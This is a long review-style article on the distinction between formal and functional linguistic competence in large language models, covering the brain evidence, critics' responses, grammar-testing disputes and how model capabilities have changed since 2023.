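# Responses to the Distinction Between Formal and Functional Linguistic Competence in Large Language Models

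## The distinction and the claims built on it

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train them to predict hidden words in a text, adjusting the model to reduce its errors. They usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for particular tasks or behaviour. The early systems wrote fluently but made mistakes in arithmetic and fact that few equally articulate adults would make. Some observers took the fluency for the beginnings of general intelligence, while others took the mistakes as proof that the models were no good even as models of language.

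Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's word forms and grammar, and of the meanings of its words and their combinations. Functional linguistic competence covers abilities that are not specific to language, such as reasoning and knowledge of the world, but that people need to do anything useful with it. The proposal to distinguish the two holds that researchers should test an LLM for each separately.

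*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* sets out the distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. The review article appeared as a preprint in January 2023 and in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024. Its joint lead authors were Kyle Mahowald, a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Anna Ivanova, a psychologist now at Georgia Tech. Their co-authors were Idan Blank of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Nancy Kanwisher, Joshua Tenenbaum and Evelina Fedorenko of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The timing helped the paper, because ChatGPT came out while the team was finishing the preprint. Other researchers had cited the preprint more than 150 times by the time the final version appeared, according to the McGovern Institute's *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning*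 (2024).

### Two fallacies

People normally hear sentences from other people, who have knowledge and goals, so they treat what someone says as evidence about that person's mind. Alan Turing based his 1950 test for machine intelligence on this habit. In the test, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahowald and colleagues think the habit misleads people about LLMs, and they name two fallacies that result.

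One error is "good at language, so good at thought". People who make it infer rich knowledge and reasoning from coherent paragraphs. This error is older than LLMs, since people attributed intelligence to Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. The other error is "bad at thought, so bad at language". Critics who make it conclude from a model's poor common sense that it is also a poor model of human language.

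These claims are logically equivalent, and the authors call one the contrapositive of the other. If skill at language guaranteed skill at thought, a failure of thought would prove a lack of skill at language. So the enthusiast and the detractor share a premise and apply it to different evidence. Ivanova told TechTalks, in *To understand language models, we must separate “language” from “thought”*, that the premise is natural because nobody has direct access to another person's thoughts, and the best way to check them is often to ask a question and listen to the answer.

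### What falls under each competence

Formal competence starts below the level of the sentence. An English speaker who has never met either string knows that "blick" could be an English word and that "bnick" could not. The same speaker can build new words in the right order ("Barack Obama-less-ness", never "Barack Obama-ness-less"). Most of the paper's attention goes to grammar, though. In "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", the verb has to agree with "dogs", even though the singular noun "bedroom" stands closer to it. Formal competence also takes in quirks that no general rule predicts: "a days" is bad English, but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. (Linguists have long used "competence" for underlying knowledge as opposed to actual performance. The six authors do not mean that, because they think the two are hard to pull apart in people and models alike.)

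Under functional competence the authors discuss four domains:

- **Formal reasoning**: logic, mathematics, computational thinking and the solving of new problems.
- **World knowledge**: facts and common sense about objects, people, events and ideas.
- **Situation modelling**: keeping track of who and what is involved as a story or conversation unfolds.
- **Social reasoning**: working out what a speaker means from the social context. "Water!" is a plea from a thirsty person in a desert and a warning from a hiker who has spotted a hidden stream.

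An ordinary conversation draws on all four.

*Dissociating Formal and Functional Linguistic Competence in Large Language Models*, a seminar talk (Ivanova, 2023), illustrates the distinction with six birds on a tree. "Three flew away, but then one came back", so the tree now holds four. A reader needs formal competence to understand that "three" and "one" refer to birds although the noun is missing, and that "but then" puts the return after the departure. The reader needs functional competence to start from six, treat leaving as subtraction and returning as addition, and compute 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. Someone who knew no English could do this second part by watching the tree. Either competence can fail without the other. "There are now five birds" is good English but gives the wrong number, while "There is now four birds" gives the right number but breaks the agreement rule of standard written English.

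Meaning is harder to classify. Under the distinction, the meanings of words and the way they combine are formal, while general conceptual knowledge, which people also use to make sense of pictures, is functional. In a talk at Stanford, Ivanova (2023) illustrated the division with pairs of sentences. "The laptop bought the teacher" is impossible because "buy" requires a subject capable of buying, and she counted knowledge of that restriction as formal competence. "The rabbit chased the fox" is merely unlikely, and she counted knowing this as functional competence. In the talk's abstract, she called the distinction "much less clear-cut" for world knowledge than for grammar and arithmetic.

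### The evidence from the brain

"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" draws its distinction between formal and functional competence from research on people, much of it from co-author Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory. That research indicates that the human brain uses different networks for language and for most other thinking.

Some of that research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity while a person does a task. Researchers first locate the person's language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, by finding which areas respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They then measure activity in those areas while the same person does a different task. The network responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. Mahowald and colleagues cite studies in which it did not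 respond when people did arithmetic, reasoned logically, read computer code, listened to music or thought about what someone else believed. Mathematics and code instead engage the multiple demand network, a group of areas active in many kinds of hard problem solving. Following a long story and inferring other people's mental states depend on still other networks.

Imaging shows which brain areas are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. To test that, researchers study people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, and especially global aphasia, in which both speech and comprehension are severely impaired. Many people with global aphasia still think well, which would not be expected if thinking depended on the language system. In *Thinking Beyond Language*, an episode of the Multiverses podcast, Ivanova described people with severe aphasia who play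 chess at the weekend and laugh at a picture of a scuba diver biting a shark.

In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) tested this by showing two men with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R., line drawings of plausible events (a policeman arresting a criminal) and implausible ones (the criminal arresting the policeman). S.A. judged the plausibility of 91.0% of the drawings correctly and P.R. 84.6%, compared with 95.7% for healthy people of the same age. The men were also asked whether a written sentence matched each drawing. S.A. scored 60.8% and P.R. 46.4%, where guessing gives 50%, while the healthy group scored 98.3%. So the men understood who was doing what to whom in the drawings but could not get it from a sentence. In healthy people, the language network did respond to the drawings, though less than to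 sentences, so it was recruited for the task but not required.

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), including Tenenbaum and Fedorenko, tested logical reasoning by having people work out hidden rules that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. Of two people with profound aphasia, one solved 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, and neither differed reliably from healthy participants. In brain scans, healthy people's language areas responded only weakly to the search for a rule, and no more strongly to harder deductions than to easier ones.

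That study also corrected a detail in the 2024 paper, which had listed logic among the tasks of the multiple demand network. Kean and colleagues found that guessing a rule did engage that network, but deducing a conclusion from premises drew on yet other areas.

Evidence of this kind comes from very few patients, because aphasia this severe is rare. S.A., one of the two people in the 2026 study, is probably the S.A. of the earlier experiment, judging by his age and the date of his illness. All the patients lost language as adults, so their cases cannot show whether a child needs language to learn to reason. Other researchers dispute how complete the separation is and whether it is relevant to machines.

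### The evidence from models, up to 2023

For formal competence, the paper relies on tests such as BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences built by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019). The sentences in each pair differ in one respect that makes one acceptable and the other not, as in "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". Researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each sentence and mark the model correct if the acceptable one is more probable, so guessing scores 50%. In 2019 the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-2, scored 81.5%. The final paper by Mahowald and colleagues reports a model at 86%, against a human baseline of 89%.

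The 86% came from a small model, not a frontier LLM. The model was entered in the BabyLM challenge, a competition that limits training text to roughly what a child might hear by the age of ten, and the paper cites the result because so little text was enough. The 89% is how often an individual person agreed with the test's answer key. When Warstadt and colleagues took a majority vote of 20 people on each pair, agreement rose to 96.4%. The paper's description of formal competence in English as "near human-level" is fair if the comparison is with one ordinary speaker.

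Rare constructions are perhaps better evidence, since a model is unlikely to have memorised them. A search of seven billion sentences found 58 examples of the pattern in "Surprising though I know it may be", and models showed some sensitivity to it.

The functional record was much worse:

- GPT-3, from 2020, did well at adding and subtracting two-digit numbers and poorly at three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. GPT-4, from 2023, had the same trouble with larger numbers.
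- Models stated falsehoods, and gave different answers when a tester reworded the question.
- Some lost track of what existed, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown."
- One group announced that LLMs had mastered tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Another group added simple controls, such as telling the character where the hidden object really was, and scores fell below chance.

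One sentence type illustrates both competences. Models recognised the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they often could not infer that the semantics was better too.

These results come from models that developers have long since replaced, so they provide little evidence about what LLMs can do today. They are worth knowing because the argument developed from them.

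### Four claims

The paper draws several conclusions from this, which readers have often accepted or rejected all together. Numbering them helps because most critics object to only some of them.

1. Formal and functional competence are distinct.
2. LLMs have largely mastered formal competence in English.
3. Word prediction alone does not reliably produce functional competence.
4. Models that use language as humans do may need separate mechanisms for the two.

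Claim 1 rests on the human evidence, so no LLM's test score could refute it as a claim about people. Whether the same distinction is useful for machines is a separate question. Claim 2 is deliberately limited to English. The paper warns against assuming the same success in languages with little written text, languages built very differently from English, or sign languages.

Claim 3 is about training on word prediction alone. Mahowald and colleagues observed that models trained this way learn grammar, and that their grammar improves greatly with more text. Functional skills improved less consistently with scale, and developers often had to add fine-tuning or connect the model to outside tools such as a calculator. A fine-tuned model that reasons well is therefore not a counterexample to claim 3, although it does narrow the gap the paper reported between the two competences. Mahowald and colleagues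 state that they are not arguing that functional competence is "out of reach" for models built on language. They allow that a model trained only on language could, in principle, acquire much of it, but they leave open how much. Their reason is that text carries a huge amount of information about the world, and that language also helps people acquire non-linguistic abilities. Babies pick up new categories more easily when they hear a name for them, and children who get access to language late are also late in reasoning about other people.

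Claim 4 is the most speculative, and the paper is inconsistent about how strongly it makes the claim. The abstract says that mastering both competences "could require" separate mechanisms. Later, the authors suggest that successful models "will need to be modular", whether designers build the parts in or the parts form during training. They then concede that a system without the brain's divisions could in theory have both competences, but still recommend designing the separation in, as "perhaps the most fail-safe path" to an AI that uses language in a human-like way.

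## Is language separate from thought, and what follows for machines?

### Cases near the line

Claim 1, that formal and functional competence are distinct, is easy to accept for verb agreement, which belongs to language, and long division, which does not. It is harder to defend for meaning, because Mahowald and colleagues count word meaning as formal and conceptual knowledge as functional. They base this division on evidence that the brain's language network responds when people retrieve a word's meaning or build the meaning of a phrase. They also cite people with semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease, who show the reverse of aphasia in that they can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures.

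Some of the paper's examples fit this scheme badly. The paper treats the models' trouble with inferences from "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as a functional failure. But someone who cannot tell what follows from such a sentence arguably does not know what the construction means, and the scheme is supposed to count the meaning of a combination of words as formal. The paper also classes "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown" as a failure of situation modelling, though a linguist could just as well call it a mistake about how "a" and "the" work.

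The paper allows pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, to count as either formal or functional competence, because some kinds of pragmatic inference probably engage the brain's language network and others engage different regions. Models fine-tuned on human feedback had done well at interpreting metaphors and polite deceits, but worse at sarcasm and at completing jokes. The paper leaves open whether the kinds that models do well are the kinds that the language network handles. A match would be interesting only if researchers had first sorted the kinds by brain imaging, because sorting them by model performance would make the match true by definition.

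These cases reflect an uncertainty about what separates formal from functional competence. The paper first defines formal competence as the capacities needed to produce and understand a given language. Later it "operationalizes" formal competence as the computations in the human language network. The two definitions mostly agree, but they can differ in some cases. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, Fedorenko says the network can handle at most eight to ten words at a time. Keeping track of who "she" is through a long paragraph seems to be part of knowing English, but much of that work would fall outside formal competence under the second definition.

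An LLM has no language network, so applying the anatomical definition to a model means finding which brain areas people use for a task and labelling the model's skill accordingly. A new brain scan could then reclassify a skill without any change in the model. The definition by ability is easier to use in testing, but under it the brain evidence gives a reason to draw a line without determining exactly where. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Kanwisher, three of the original paper's six authors, have since conceded part of this. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, calls the boundary "somewhat elusive", especially for meaning.

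### Adults, children and learners

In an early response to the preprint, *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) objected that adults may use different mechanisms for language and thought without having developed the two separately. They added that syntax seems to limit which thoughts people can express, and that turning a concept into a word changes the concept. The reasoning tasks that researchers give to people with aphasia would miss these kinds of influence. Even word frequency, perhaps the simplest statistic in a language, can reflect how people perceive the world. They concluded that a sharp line between language and the rest of cognition is untenable.

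The point about development is right, but it doesn't refute claim 1 for adults. "Untenable" is also too strong, because language can carry traces of perception even if different mechanisms handle the two.

The objection matters more for machines. An LLM in training is acquiring whatever abilities it has from text, so in this respect a child may be a better comparison than an adult who has lost language after a lifetime of thinking. If hearing language helps a child learn to reason about other people, as the six authors accept, then the separation of the two systems in adults is weak evidence about how much a learner can get from language.

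Leivada and colleagues also doubt claim 2, that LLMs have largely mastered formal competence in English. They showed ChatGPT sentences in which the verb agreed with the wrong noun, and it only sometimes caught the error. It defended one such sentence by saying that the past-tense verb "was" agreed with "sounds". They argue that a person might overlook the error but would never give that explanation. This evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of exchanges with a chatbot from 2023, and the model had to justify its verdicts as well as reach them.

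Another of their examples better shows how hard the distinction is to apply. ChatGPT rejected a sentence about a child having breakfast with dirty socks, apparently because it took the socks to be part of the meal. They present this as a failure of word prediction. But English grammar permits both readings, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of breakfast, so the mistake could equally count as a failure of functional competence.

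### Testing thought through text

Other critics kept the distinction and questioned the verdict on the models. van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, call it a useful one to make "whether one buys into its neural grounding or not". They reject the view that LLMs can master only the formal side. (The final version of the paper does not hold that view either.)

Their main argument is that the methods used to test LLMs made it hard to separate thinking from language. A person with aphasia can compose music or solve a logic puzzle without using a sentence, so researchers can observe the thinking apart from the language. But the tests of common sense and social reasoning that researchers were giving to LLMs were all in text. A model that passes may have reasoned about the situation, or it may have used some relation between the wording of the question and the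 wording of the answer. Failure is ambiguous too, since the test may be a poor way to draw out an ability the model has.

Tests borrowed from psychology are also hard to interpret when given to LLMs. In one, a child sees that a Smarties box contains a pencil, then has to predict what a friend who has not looked inside will expect to find. Psychologists have a fair idea that this measures a child's ability to keep a friend's false belief apart from their own true one. Nobody knows whether it measures the same thing in an LLM. Van Dijk and colleagues also object to all-or-nothing scoring, because people reason unevenly and make many mistakes without anyone concluding that they cannot think. They recommend running each item many times, rewording it, and recording the model's confidence. Recording that a wrong answer was given with 51% confidence provides more information than only marking it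 wrong.

These arguments equally weaken a confident "no" and a confident "yes" to the question of whether LLMs think. Van Dijk and colleagues accept this and want to suspend judgement. The arguments also give a reason to keep the distinction between formal and functional competence, because anyone who worries that a model is passing a reasoning test by using its language skills already needs separate names for language skill and reasoning.

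In the second half of their article, van Dijk and colleagues discuss what "real" understanding would be. Critics of LLMs often appeal to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The room seems from outside to understand Chinese, but Searle argues that nothing inside it does. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that an outside observer would notice no difference if a fluent speaker took the rule-follower's place. Mental states are never visible in other people either, and people attribute them because doing so is useful. For example, someone who sees a man running towards a bus stop can assume that he wants to catch the bus and predict that he will wave at the driver. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that it can be reasonable to treat an LLM the same way if that helps users to explain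 its errors or decide what to type next. Scientists may have grounds to hold back, because they also need their descriptions to fit with other theories of the mind.

This is a persuasive account of how people talk about chatbots, but it has less force against Mahowald and colleagues, whom the article lists among those denying LLMs "real" understanding. They argue from performance, such as whether a model multiplies correctly or keeps track of a story, and a pragmatist can accept all of those results.

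### Shallow and deep understanding

Casto and colleagues propose that understanding comes in two depths, which neuroscientists can tell apart by which brain systems take part. One of their examples is "More people have been to Russia than I have", a sentence that sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what it claims.

On their account, the language system recognises words, combines them and builds an approximate meaning from what it has learned about how people use them. They call this shallow understanding, because the system "only knows how people talk about" things. For deep understanding, the brain must export that approximate meaning to other systems, which build models of the people, objects and places described. Part of the evidence is that language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence, as to a sensible sentence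 about walking a dog. The authors see this as an advantage, because a system that accepted only plausible sentences could not take in surprising news.

The best evidence for export comes from reasoning about other minds. An area near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes responds when people read about what a character believes, even when they aren't asked about it. It also responds to silent films that call for the same kind of inference. The evidence for physical reasoning and navigation is more preliminary, and the authors acknowledge that some studies have found no export. They also point out that there is no agreed behavioural measure of how deeply a person has understood something. Without one, it is hard to see how an experiment could refute the claim that deep understanding needs export.

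The proposal is also a reply to neuroscientists who deny that language has a specialised network. Words and stories produce responses across much of the cortex, and some researchers have concluded that "the entire brain is at work". Casto and colleagues accept that these responses occur but dispute the conclusion. They hold that all language passes through the core system first, and that the other regions also respond to pictures and other non-verbal input. In their view, responding to language does not make a region part of the language system, just as responding to visual input does not make it part of the visual system.

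This hypothesis reconciles much conflicting data, although information probably flows in both directions between the language system and other systems. The authors grant that gestures, surroundings and world knowledge affect how people process a sentence, and that no single method can yet show how the language system passes information on. They also say that their hypothesis does not depend on whether the later stages count as "language" or "cognition". That avoids most disputes over labels but makes the original distinction somewhat less tidy, because understanding a sentence now starts in one system and continues in several others.

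Fedorenko put it more bluntly in Quanta Magazine, describing the language network as "a glorified parser" and a set of pointers to meanings stored elsewhere in the brain, with the thinking happening outside it. Asked whether everyone has, in effect, an LLM in their head, she answered "Pretty much", then compared the network to *early* LLMs, which learned the regularities of language and how words relate to each other. Casto and colleagues use GPT-2, from 2019, as their example of such a model. The comparison is about the brain's language network and does not imply that every later LLM is equally shallow.

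### Riley's argument against the AI industry

In November 2025 The Verge published "Large language mistake", in which Benjamin Riley used this research to argue that the AI boom rests on a confusion. His premises are that, according to current neuroscience, human thinking is largely independent of human language, and that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their rivals are "at their core" models of language (quoted in beSpacific's *Large language mistake*). They find correlations in vast amounts of text and predict what should come next. Riley concludes that there is little reason to expect ever better language modelling to produce an intelligence that equals or surpasses ours. This conclusion set off a long discussion under Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*.

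The first premise draws on a 2024 *Nature* article by Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought". The premise is reasonably secure for adults, and Riley does not overstate it. In an extract in Briefly's *Is language the same as intelligence?*, he grants that people use language to think and denies only that language and thought are the same.

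The argument goes wrong in its second premise, because "model of language" can mean either a system trained on language or a system that has learned nothing except language. The first meaning describes LLMs well enough. But Riley's conclusion follows only if LLMs have learned nothing except language, and no study of the human brain can show that.

In *The Larger Language Mistake*, the pseudonymous blogger rollofthedice2 makes this objection using the *Nature* article itself. Fedorenko and her co-authors wrote that language "only reflects, rather than gives rise to, the signature sophistication of human cognition". The blogger argues that a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects, so separate brain areas for language and reasoning do not show that text contains no reasoning. For example, people do sums largely outside the language network, but a page of worked sums still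 contains arithmetic, and a model can reduce its prediction errors on that page by learning to add.

Some evidence suggests that models do recover such structure. Van Dijk and colleagues cite a model trained only on lists of moves in a board game, which came to represent the state of the board. They also cite language models whose internal arrangement of colours corresponded to how people perceive colours.

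The objection defeats Riley's inference but does not prove the opposite. Rollofthedice2 also claims that any system able to process language can reason over the structure that language encodes. This does not follow, because a particular training method may fail to extract a pattern that text contains. Some knowledge is also scarce in text because, as Mahowald and colleagues observe, people seldom write down what everybody knows. In a reply to his critics, Riley adds skills such as riding a bicycle, which people can perform but not easily explain. The blogger answers that a sufficiently detailed description would let a reader infer what riding involves. Perhaps it would, but the reader might still be unable to ride.

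The blogger also reports giving Claude Opus 4.5 a well-known parody of a scientific paper in which the word "chicken" replaces every content word. Claude inferred from the layout and numbers that the original was probably about image or video compression. This is a nice demonstration but weak evidence, since discussions of the parody could easily have been in the training data.

Riley argues that a person without language can still reason and fall in love, while an LLM without language is left with nothing. The blogger replies that a brain without neural activity is also left with nothing. This reply seems fair, because Riley's comparison removes only one faculty from the person but removes the entire medium in which the machine operates.

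In his reply to critics, Riley states his position more narrowly, saying that scaling up linguistic data will not be enough to deliver the industry's promises. That is close to claim 3, about the limits of word prediction alone. But the 2024 paper on formal and functional competence by Mahowald and colleagues does not rule out that a model could learn much more from text, and it treats fine-tuning and added components as promising ways to get further. Commenting on the *Nature* article, the education technologist Stephen Downes accepted that language is for communication and that this limits LLMs, but not that it limits AI based on neural networks in general. Finding out whether current models reason requires testing them, because the location of reasoning in the human brain cannot settle the question in advance.

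### The essay in court

Within days, Judge F. Kay Behm, a federal judge in Michigan, cited Riley's essay in an order dated 2 December 2025 (*Jarrus v. Governor of Michigan*, No. 25-cv-11168). Michael Jarrus and his mother, who had no lawyer, had filed a document citing real court decisions for things those decisions did not say. The document objected to a magistrate judge's earlier warning to them about using generative AI, and it still contained the phrase "Here's the revised Paragraph 2". According to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025), Behm fined them $300 each for three misrepresented citations and took Jarrus's $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription as evidence that he could pay something.

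Behm cites the essay when explaining why it did not help that the cases were real. She wrote that a litigant who overstates a precedent might be able to reason from what the court held to the new situation, but an LLM "does not reason in the way a litigant must". She added that LLMs do not perform the "metacognitive processes" needed to comply with Rule 11, the federal rule that requires legal arguments to have a basis in existing law or a serious case for changing it. In the next sentence, she cites Riley for the claim that LLMs "emulate the communicative function of language" and not the separate process of thinking. The Volokh extract omits this citation, but Evans Legal's *Problems with “Chatbots* includes it.

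The passage cites only Riley's essay, and no scientific work, for that description of LLMs, so the order is poor evidence about machine reasoning. The fines did not depend on the description either. Rule 11 holds the people who file a document responsible for it, and these two had filed citations without checking them after being warned. They would have been equally at fault if ChatGPT had reached a wrong answer through careful reasoning. Mealey's *Judge Won't Reconsider Sanctions For Pro Se Plaintiffs' Misuse Of AI* (January 2026) reported that a federal judge in Michigan had refused to reconsider $600 in sanctions against a mother and son, evidently the same pair, who had argued that they had limited means.

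## How large is the gap between formal and functional competence now?

According to Claims 2 and 3, LLMs have largely mastered English, but word prediction alone does not make them reliable at reasoning or the other functional skills. Since 2023, critics have disputed the first point, and newer models have made much of the evidence for the second outdated.

### Two ways to test grammar

Leivada and Dentella, who had tried a handful of sentences on ChatGPT in their response to the preprint, later ran a larger experiment with the psychologist Fritz Günther, reported in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023). They used 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight points of grammar such as the order of adverbs. They asked two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each sentence was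 grammatically correct, and repeated the question ten times. They also put the sentences to 80 people.

The models' grammaticality judgments were right 57% of the time. About three-quarters of their answers were "yes", so they did fairly well on grammatical sentences and no better than chance on ungrammatical ones. They often gave different answers when the same sentence was repeated. People were far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences, answered more consistently, and improved with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules of grammar.

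Mahowald and Ivanova, who led the original paper, were among the five people who replied. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the question tests a model's ability to talk about grammar as well as its grammatical competence. They used the BLiMP method instead, pairing each sentence with a new one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar. The models scored at or near the maximum on everything except centre embedding, where clauses sit inside one another ("The cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was stale"). People had also done badly on those sentences, getting 47% correct.

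Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key, since 43% of people had accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", a sentence marked wrong in the key. They then gave four models the same instructions that people had seen, which asked for a C or an N. The two GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people, even under the original key.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued that a sentence is grammatical or ungrammatical regardless of how it compares with another. They looked for a cut-off in Hu and colleagues' probability data that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted the response "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of "C".

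The cut-off seems a poor test. A sentence's probability depends on its length and on how common its words are, so "I eated an apple" may well be more probable than most of the correct sentences in a medical textbook. The low scores show that raw probability does not measure grammaticality, which is why researchers compare matched pairs. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey of this research, notes that most behavioural studies avoid asking models directly, because the answers are unreliable and may understate a model's syntactic competence.

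Dentella and colleagues had anticipated this defence, arguing that if researchers can dismiss any failed test as unsuitable for models, the claim that models know grammar becomes unfalsifiable. The worry is reasonable, but GPT-4's score is the best answer to it, because GPT-4 took the critics' own test without a partner sentence to help it. The critics quote one odd reply without saying how many others there were, and that reply does not invalidate the result.

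### A reasoning model's grammar

The dispute moved on to reasoning models, which are LLMs trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. The model counted the letters in "strawberry" and worked out what pronouns referred to, but failed many of the harder prompts. Murphy and colleagues explicitly disagreed with Mahowald and colleagues, concluding that such models have not yet achieved formal competence.

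Many of the prompts require much more than a command of English. One calls for a tree diagram in the style of Minimalist syntax, a technical theory of grammar. Another calls for ten sentences that each break two different rules so that the result is acceptable. Most fluent speakers would fail both. These tasks involve reasoning about language, so under the original definitions they look more like tests of functional competence.

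Other prompts do test ordinary judgement, but some of the model's errors there are ones that people make:

- It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", the same illusion as "More people have been to Russia than I have".
- It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which is missing a verb. This is centre embedding again, where people had scored below chance.
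- Out of 16 sentences, it correctly rejected all 11 that Murphy and colleagues count as ungrammatical, but it also rejected three of the five they count as grammatical. One of the three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which they defend on the grounds that Saul could be a pet offered as a prize.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that they have no human scores for comparison. Without those scores, the list of 16 is weak evidence that the model's grammar is worse than a person's. When they asked for an ungrammatical sentence, the model at first produced strange but grammatical ones. That failure is harder to excuse, because a few random words would have been enough.

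Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position in their 2026 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argue that LLMs have learned enough about language to inform linguistics but do not make linguistic theory redundant.

### Who did what to whom

Formal competence also includes the meaning of combined words, and the evidence for claim 2 is thinner here. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple case, whether models can work out who acted on whom in a sentence. The team chose this task because it relies heavily on the brain's language network, so poor reasoning could not explain a failure. Blank, the team's senior member, also co-wrote the original paper.

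The researchers studied four models trained only on word prediction: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. The largest had eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers recorded the models' internal activity as they processed a sentence such as "The lawyer saved the author", rather than asking them questions. They then compared this with the activity for "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning in a different form, and for "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same form but the opposite meaning.

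In all four models, the sentence with the opposite meaning produced the more similar activity. When 117 people rated how similar such sentences were, they rated the one with the opposite meaning as less similar.

The information might still have been present in a small part of each model. To look for it, the team wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 structures ("It was the milk that the man gave the woman"). They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activity whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on structures it had not seen. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. For comparison, about 70% of people rated the sentences with matching roles as more similar.

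The classifier did much better on BERT's attention heads, which set how much each word's representation draws on the other words, and it reached 79% on the best head. So BERT had learned from word prediction to identify who did what to whom, but this information had little influence on its overall representation of a sentence.

The models do differ from people here, though perhaps by less than the first experiment suggests. Tracking a sentence's exact form helps a model predict the next word, while a person asked about similarity can ignore it. The comparison is also between the models' internal activity and people's deliberate ratings. Denning and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and point to earlier studies that found information about these roles in human brain activity. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, but all four are small and old by current standards. In these models,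 at least, mastery of grammar did not bring an equally human-like grasp of sentence meaning.

### How the authors changed their verdict

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months after the preprint, and Mahowald and colleagues assessed LLMs more favorably in the 2024 version of their paper. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that LLMs "still fail at functional competence tasks", and in the text they described the models' functional competence as "in its infancy". In 2024 they called it "uneven" and "spotty". They also replaced the phrase "the failure of large language models" in the heading of the section on this evidence with "non-augmented LLMs fall short". They became more confident about formal competence too, writing in 2023 that models were "on track to acquiring" it and in 2024 that they had it to a "substantial" degree.

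The idea behind "non-augmented" was already in the preprint, so it wasn't an exception added after GPT-4 did well. The preprint used "LLMs" mainly to mean "pure" models such as the original GPT-3, trained only to predict text. It described ChatGPT as more than just an LLM, because its developers had also trained it on human feedback.

Some of the preprint's evidence dated quickly. In one study it cites, people and GPT-3 had to explain how to get a sofa onto a roof, with more and more tools forbidden. Judges rated the human answers at about 5 out of 7 throughout, while GPT-3's ratings fell from 3.6 to 2.7, and it ended up advising people to cut the bottom off the sofa. The preprint also stated that LLMs were "by design" incapable of tracking information over long contexts, since most could take in no more than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Current models can take in whole books.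 That does not prove that they follow the plot, but the context limit was a feature of particular models, not a result of training on language.

### Mathematics, and Fedorenko's change of mind

The change has been greatest in formal reasoning. The failures in the original paper included three-digit addition. In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib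 communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end (Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). The proof was therefore joint work, but arithmetic can no longer serve as an example of what LLMs cannot do.

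Fedorenko has said she was surprised when reasoning models did much better at mathematics and code than earlier models. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, she recalls being among those who thought neural networks that could reason were "still going to be a long ways off".

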